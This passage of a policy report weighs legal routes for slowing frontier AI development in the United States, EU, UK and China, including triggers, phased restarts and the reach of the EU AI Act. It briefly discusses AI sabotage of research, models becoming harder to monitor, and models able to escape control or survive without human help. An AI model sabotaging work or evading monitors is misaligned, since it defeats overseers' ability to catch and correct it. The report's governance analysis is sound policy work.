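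The clause would still have weaknesses. Tests of public models reveal nothing about a secret government project, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate foreign progress. More fundamentally, the clause would end the slowdown when competition was closest, which may also be when the models are most dangerous, and a legislature that accepts the competition objection has to accept that risk.

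### Turning a national limit into an international one

The AI Futures Project thinks a country acting alone can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. Barnett agrees with Koonin that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, but draws the opposite conclusion, that lasting restraint needs international inspection. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

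A national statute can prepare for an international agreement by letting the regulator share chip records with foreign inspectors and replace its own limits with those in the agreement. American officials would have to adopt each change to the limits themselves. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the treaty protecting the ozone layer were not binding American law, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body.

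Preparation also affects how much an agreement costs. Barnett writes that if neither side trusted the other's chip monitoring, both might have to switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Companies would then lose the income from serving customers, which a compute ration is meant to protect.

### Whether to start now

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should apply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which it defines as the point when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think strict limits today would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit.

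The case for waiting is that the lead over foreign competitors is limited, so a month of delay used on today's models may not be available later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety work. The case for starting early is that officials and auditors need practice, and that a government that plans to act later may change its mind or notice the need too late. All the project's members favor trying moderate limits now, including a rule that reserves 5–20% of compute for safety research.

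In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI, and judges how reversible each would be.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new approaches to AI, or gains from running models longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing it; releasing one that can survive without human help |
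| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread over small sites; failed research limits; public dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; company lobbying; refusal of foreign inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are his judgement, but the reasons are concrete. A government can rebuild an inspectorate, but it can't make researchers forget a method or prove that every copy of a model is gone. There would also be no clear warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do.

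Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor. A system that fully automates software engineering might well qualify. If so, a law triggered by that system would take effect just after one of the events he considers almost impossible to reverse.

His own recommendations stop short of a slowdown. He wants governments to locate existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, encourage small buyers to rent chips rather than own them, and require reports on what models can do. These steps would give up little of the lead, so the competition objection hardly applies to them. A statute could therefore start the registers, auditors and pilot programs at once and hold the strict limits in reserve.

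The slowdown would then need a trigger that officials can check. Inspectors can't measure what a company would prefer to do with its programmers, and the company would profit from not disclosing it. Auditors could instead track how much code reaches a developer's systems that no person has written or reviewed. A fixed date, such as January 2029, could serve as a backstop if they failed to agree.

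### Ending the slowdown

Many emergency laws expire unless Congress renews them. This protects companies from a rule that is no longer needed, but it also lets a few legislators end the rule by blocking a vote. In July 2023, the Homeland Security Department lost its power to enforce security rules at high-risk chemical plants because Congress let the program lapse. A slowdown law could put an expiry date on the limit alone and make the chip register and auditors permanent. The regulator could renew the limit each year by publishing new findings, which would also help the government defend a long pause in court.

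Another drawback of a publicly known expiry date is that companies would prepare for it by buying chips, designing their next models and storing training data. It would be better to tie the end of the slowdown to evidence.

American officials have previously had to decide what evidence is enough to end a pause in research. In October 2014, the government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a procedure for reviewing such experiments, though nobody had shown that they were safe. An AI slowdown that ended the same way would give governments time to build institutions, but would not guarantee that anyone had solved the technical problem.

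A stricter law could set a test for each safeguard. For example, if auditors secretly planted 300 acts of sabotage in a developer's research and its monitoring caught them all, the auditors could be about 95% confident that the monitoring misses fewer than 1% of such acts. The test would not cover kinds of sabotage the auditors had not imagined, so the developer would still need a safety case for its whole operation.

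Ending the limit could cause a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to "dry tinder", although it worries about this more for a long international agreement than for a national slowdown. Under a compute ration, the chips would be serving customers, but once the ration ended, a company with a million chips could increase the number it uses for research from 50,000 to 500,000 within days. After a full pause of two years, a company that had doubled its chips and improved its methods threefold each year could train its next model with 18 times the effective compute of its last. Without the pause, it would probably have built several models in between, and testers could have examined each one.

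The law can restore those intermediate steps. It could double the research share every three months, from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%, and allow each new model no more than three times the effective compute of the last one that passed its tests. The 18-fold jump would then take three models instead of one. Regulators and companies would argue over how much improved methods add to effective compute, but even a rough estimate would be enough to prevent the largest jumps.

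These steps take time, and a rival could pull ahead in the meantime. If the slowdown ended because China was about to catch up, there would be intense pressure to skip them. Congress would have to decide in advance whether the loosening clause may override the tests between models. Allowing this could end the slowdown in the kind of rush it was meant to prevent, while forbidding it might leave the United States behind for some months.

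## The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Commission can already order a frontier model off the EU market. The United Kingdom has no AI statute, but its ministers have broad emergency powers, and in China officials approve public chatbots before release. These powers mainly cover products, so governments can't easily use them to limit training or research inside a company.

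### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. CSIS notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models as systemic risks. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

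The Commission has enforced these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, its full powers start a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

An investigation usually starts with a request for documents. If the answers are inadequate, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lets the Commission demand the source code, the weights and access to the computers that host the model, up to everything an employee can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. METR's access at Anthropic, by contrast, is voluntary.

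The European Commission's strongest power, set out on its *Article 93* page, is to "request" that a company comply with the act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum is $1.95 billion, or about 11 days' revenue, while California's highest fine for one violation is less than 1% of one day's revenue.

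In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach of the act and a risk of serious damage. This power comes from the Commission's own procedural regulation. The act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention it, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislature had not granted. The Commission would cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission's power to end breaches of competition law implied a power to take urgent interim measures.

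So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of safety incidents at each company and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

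The office is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people. Uuk summarises an open letter that criticises the strictest duties for still depending on companies' self-declarations and asks the EU to develop the capacity to check their compute use. The EU would need that capacity from the first day of a slowdown.

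The Commission also has to consider American retaliation. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). He might object less if the United States had its own slowdown.

### Why the AI Act cannot pause training

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into use. The European Commission's web page *Scope and objectives* gives the same reading. The EU kept this exemption when it amended the act in July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

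One duty applies earlier. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. The developer may learn this before training ends, so officials could know about a large run in advance and still have no power to stop it.

It is less clear whether the act covers a finished model that only its developer uses. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question and sets out the best argument that the act applies. To have a model do research, a developer has to connect it to tools, data and computers, which makes the model part of an *AI system*. The act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. According to recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the act's articles, a model built into such a system counts as "placed on the market", so the developer's duties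 begin.

This argument has at least two problems. First, the same recital exempts a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would say that its research assistant qualifies, while the Commission could reply that next year's product depends on the assistant. Second, recitals can help judges interpret a rule but cannot create one.

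The act separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo doubts that this would cover research meant to produce better commercial models. He compares the AI Act with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than work on products. By that comparison, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but one that helped design its developer's next flagship model would not. He accepts that the line between the two is blurred, because general findings may later improve products.

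Whether the act applies also depends on location. If staff in California use an unreleased model on computers in Texas, there is little basis for applying it. Pistillo suggests that the act might apply if the developer sent the model's research output to colleagues in Europe, but a developer could avoid this by keeping the output in America.

Even if courts accepted all of Pistillo's arguments, the act would only make the developer assess and reduce the risks of internal use. It would not limit how many chips the developer used for research or how soon it could use a new model. A market ban would not set these limits either, because a company could give up European sales and continue training elsewhere.

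A European slowdown would therefore need an amendment that starts the duties at training and sets a limit. To influence developers outside Europe, the EU could bar from its market all models from any company that had broken the limit anywhere. The original act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, but the July 2026 amendments took under eight months, which is a better guide to how quickly the EU can act when governments want a change.

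Article 122 of the EU's main treaty offers a faster route by letting member governments adopt emergency economic measures without a vote in the European Parliament. In 2022 they used it to cut electricity demand, adopting the measure about three weeks after the Commission proposed it. But the article deals with economic difficulties, such as shortages, and using it to pause AI would require a very strained reading.

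### Proportionality and national security

EU courts would ask whether a limit was *proportionate*, meaning that it could achieve its aim and no milder measure would work as well. Developers would also rely on the freedom to conduct a business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but this protects them less than it seems to. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster that had paid for exclusive football rights had to let rivals show short extracts for almost nothing. The Court of Justice upheld the rule and said that governments may restrict business in many ways for the public interest.

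Uncertainty about the danger would not by itself make the limit unlawful. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on feeding an antibiotic to farm animals, which was meant to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant and infecting people. The EU's scientific advisers had seen no immediate risk. The court held that officials need not wait for proof of harm but may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face would help the Commission show that the risk is more than hypothetical. A limit on research would be harder to defend than a limit on training, because the Charter also protects scientific research.

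The EU could not bind its members' armed forces. Its treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A government could therefore continue frontier research in a military program while its companies obeyed the limit.

A member state could not exempt an ordinary commercial developer merely by citing national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice applied EU law to French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies keep customers' data, even though the governments wanted the data partly for national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the act's exemption contradicts earlier rulings of this kind, and that authorities will struggle to separate national security from ordinary public security. It could be unclear whether the exemption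 covers a model that serves both an army and paying customers.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. No frontier AI bill has followed. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot fine them, stop a release or compel them to hand anything over. Britain matters to a slowdown partly because Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is headquartered in London.

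The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is the closest existing UK law. It lets ministers block or impose conditions on deals that threaten national security. Breaches carry fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers purchases of companies and of assets, including source code and algorithms. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

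Ministers could probably use the act to stop a foreign company from acquiring a British laboratory or a copy of its weights. They might even argue that they can review a long lease of AI chips, since the act covers rights to use equipment. But a laboratory that trains a model with its own staff on its own chips acquires nothing, so ministers cannot use the act to intervene.

The UK government has much broader powers in an emergency. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, it can make temporary regulations if an emergency is happening or about to happen, including any situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow property to be confiscated, so they could be used to stop a training run. The need must be urgent, and existing laws must be inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament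 approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

The government can make new emergency regulations, but a year's pause would require 13 consecutive sets, each with its own finding of urgency. The maximum prison term for breaking them is three months, which might not deter a developer that expected to earn billions. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers chose to rely on other laws instead of these powers.

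An ordinary statute would be a better basis, and Parliament can pass one in a day. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it held a special sitting to stop the Chinese owner of British Steel from closing two blast furnaces, and by that evening ministers had legal power to direct how the company used its plant. A similar act could limit the use of a data center. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, although they can declare that it violates human rights and leave Parliament to respond. An act written in one day would probably have gaps. It could not stop Google from moving the work to another country unless it covered what British companies and residents do abroad.

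### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for approval before they launch a general-purpose chatbot. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

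The assessment is mainly about content. A technical standard from 2024 requires providers to test the model with at least 1,000 questions, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Passing it shows little about whether a model could escape control or speed up AI research.

Chinese officials could use this process to pause releases without changing the rules. The press regulator approved no new video games between July 2021 and April 2022, and gave no public explanation. But the *Interim Measures* expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so on paper the gap in coverage of internal AI development is as wide as in Europe.

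Since December 2023, China's research ethics rules have required institutions to submit some sensitive research to an ethics committee and then to a second panel of experts. This includes research on models that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. A frontier model might qualify, and the review applies to research before release. However, the published rules set no ceiling on compute, and outsiders know little about how strictly the committees treat large AI companies.

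The Chinese state also has influence that does not depend on AI rules. State-owned telecoms companies run many large data centers, and a national plan has steered new ones towards eight regional hubs since 2022. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If officials can block chip purchases, they can probably also limit how many chips a company uses for training. It is not publicly known whether they have ever done so to slow a model's development.

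Private companies have little chance of resisting. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly against the regulator's wishes. Within four days, the Cyberspace Administration had opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A company can sue a Chinese agency, but the courts operate under the Communist Party's leadership and are unlikely to overturn a decision that senior leaders support.

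To support a lasting slowdown, China would need to extend its filing system to training and internal use, test for the relevant dangers, and publish a limit. A private instruction might bind Chinese companies just as well, but foreign governments would have no way to know what it required or when officials had withdrawn it.

### How they compare with the United States

| | Speed of action | Reach over internal development | Checks against abuse |
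|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hours under export law; a new limit needs an act of Congress | Little: export controls can keep foreign staff away from weights | Independent courts, though a ruling may take months |
| European Union | Quick interim bans on sale; eight months or more for a new limit | None over training; disputed over internal use | The company gets at least 21 days to answer before a fine, and can go to court |
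| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations at once; a statute in as little as a day | None in normal times; temporary but broad in an emergency | Parliament must approve regulations, and courts can cancel them, but courts cannot cancel a statute |
| China | Days, often without a new law | Little in published rules, probably a great deal in practice | Weak: courts seldom resist the leadership |

The EU has stronger powers than the United States to compel access to models, and its fines are large enough to matter to a big developer. Its main weakness is that most frontier companies train their models and do their research elsewhere. The United States has the companies but no clear statute.

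Britain and China could both act quickly, for different reasons. A British government with a majority can change the law in a day, but it has to do so in public, and voters can remove it. Chinese officials may not need to change the law, which would make it easier for them to start a slowdown and just as easy to end one without telling anybody.
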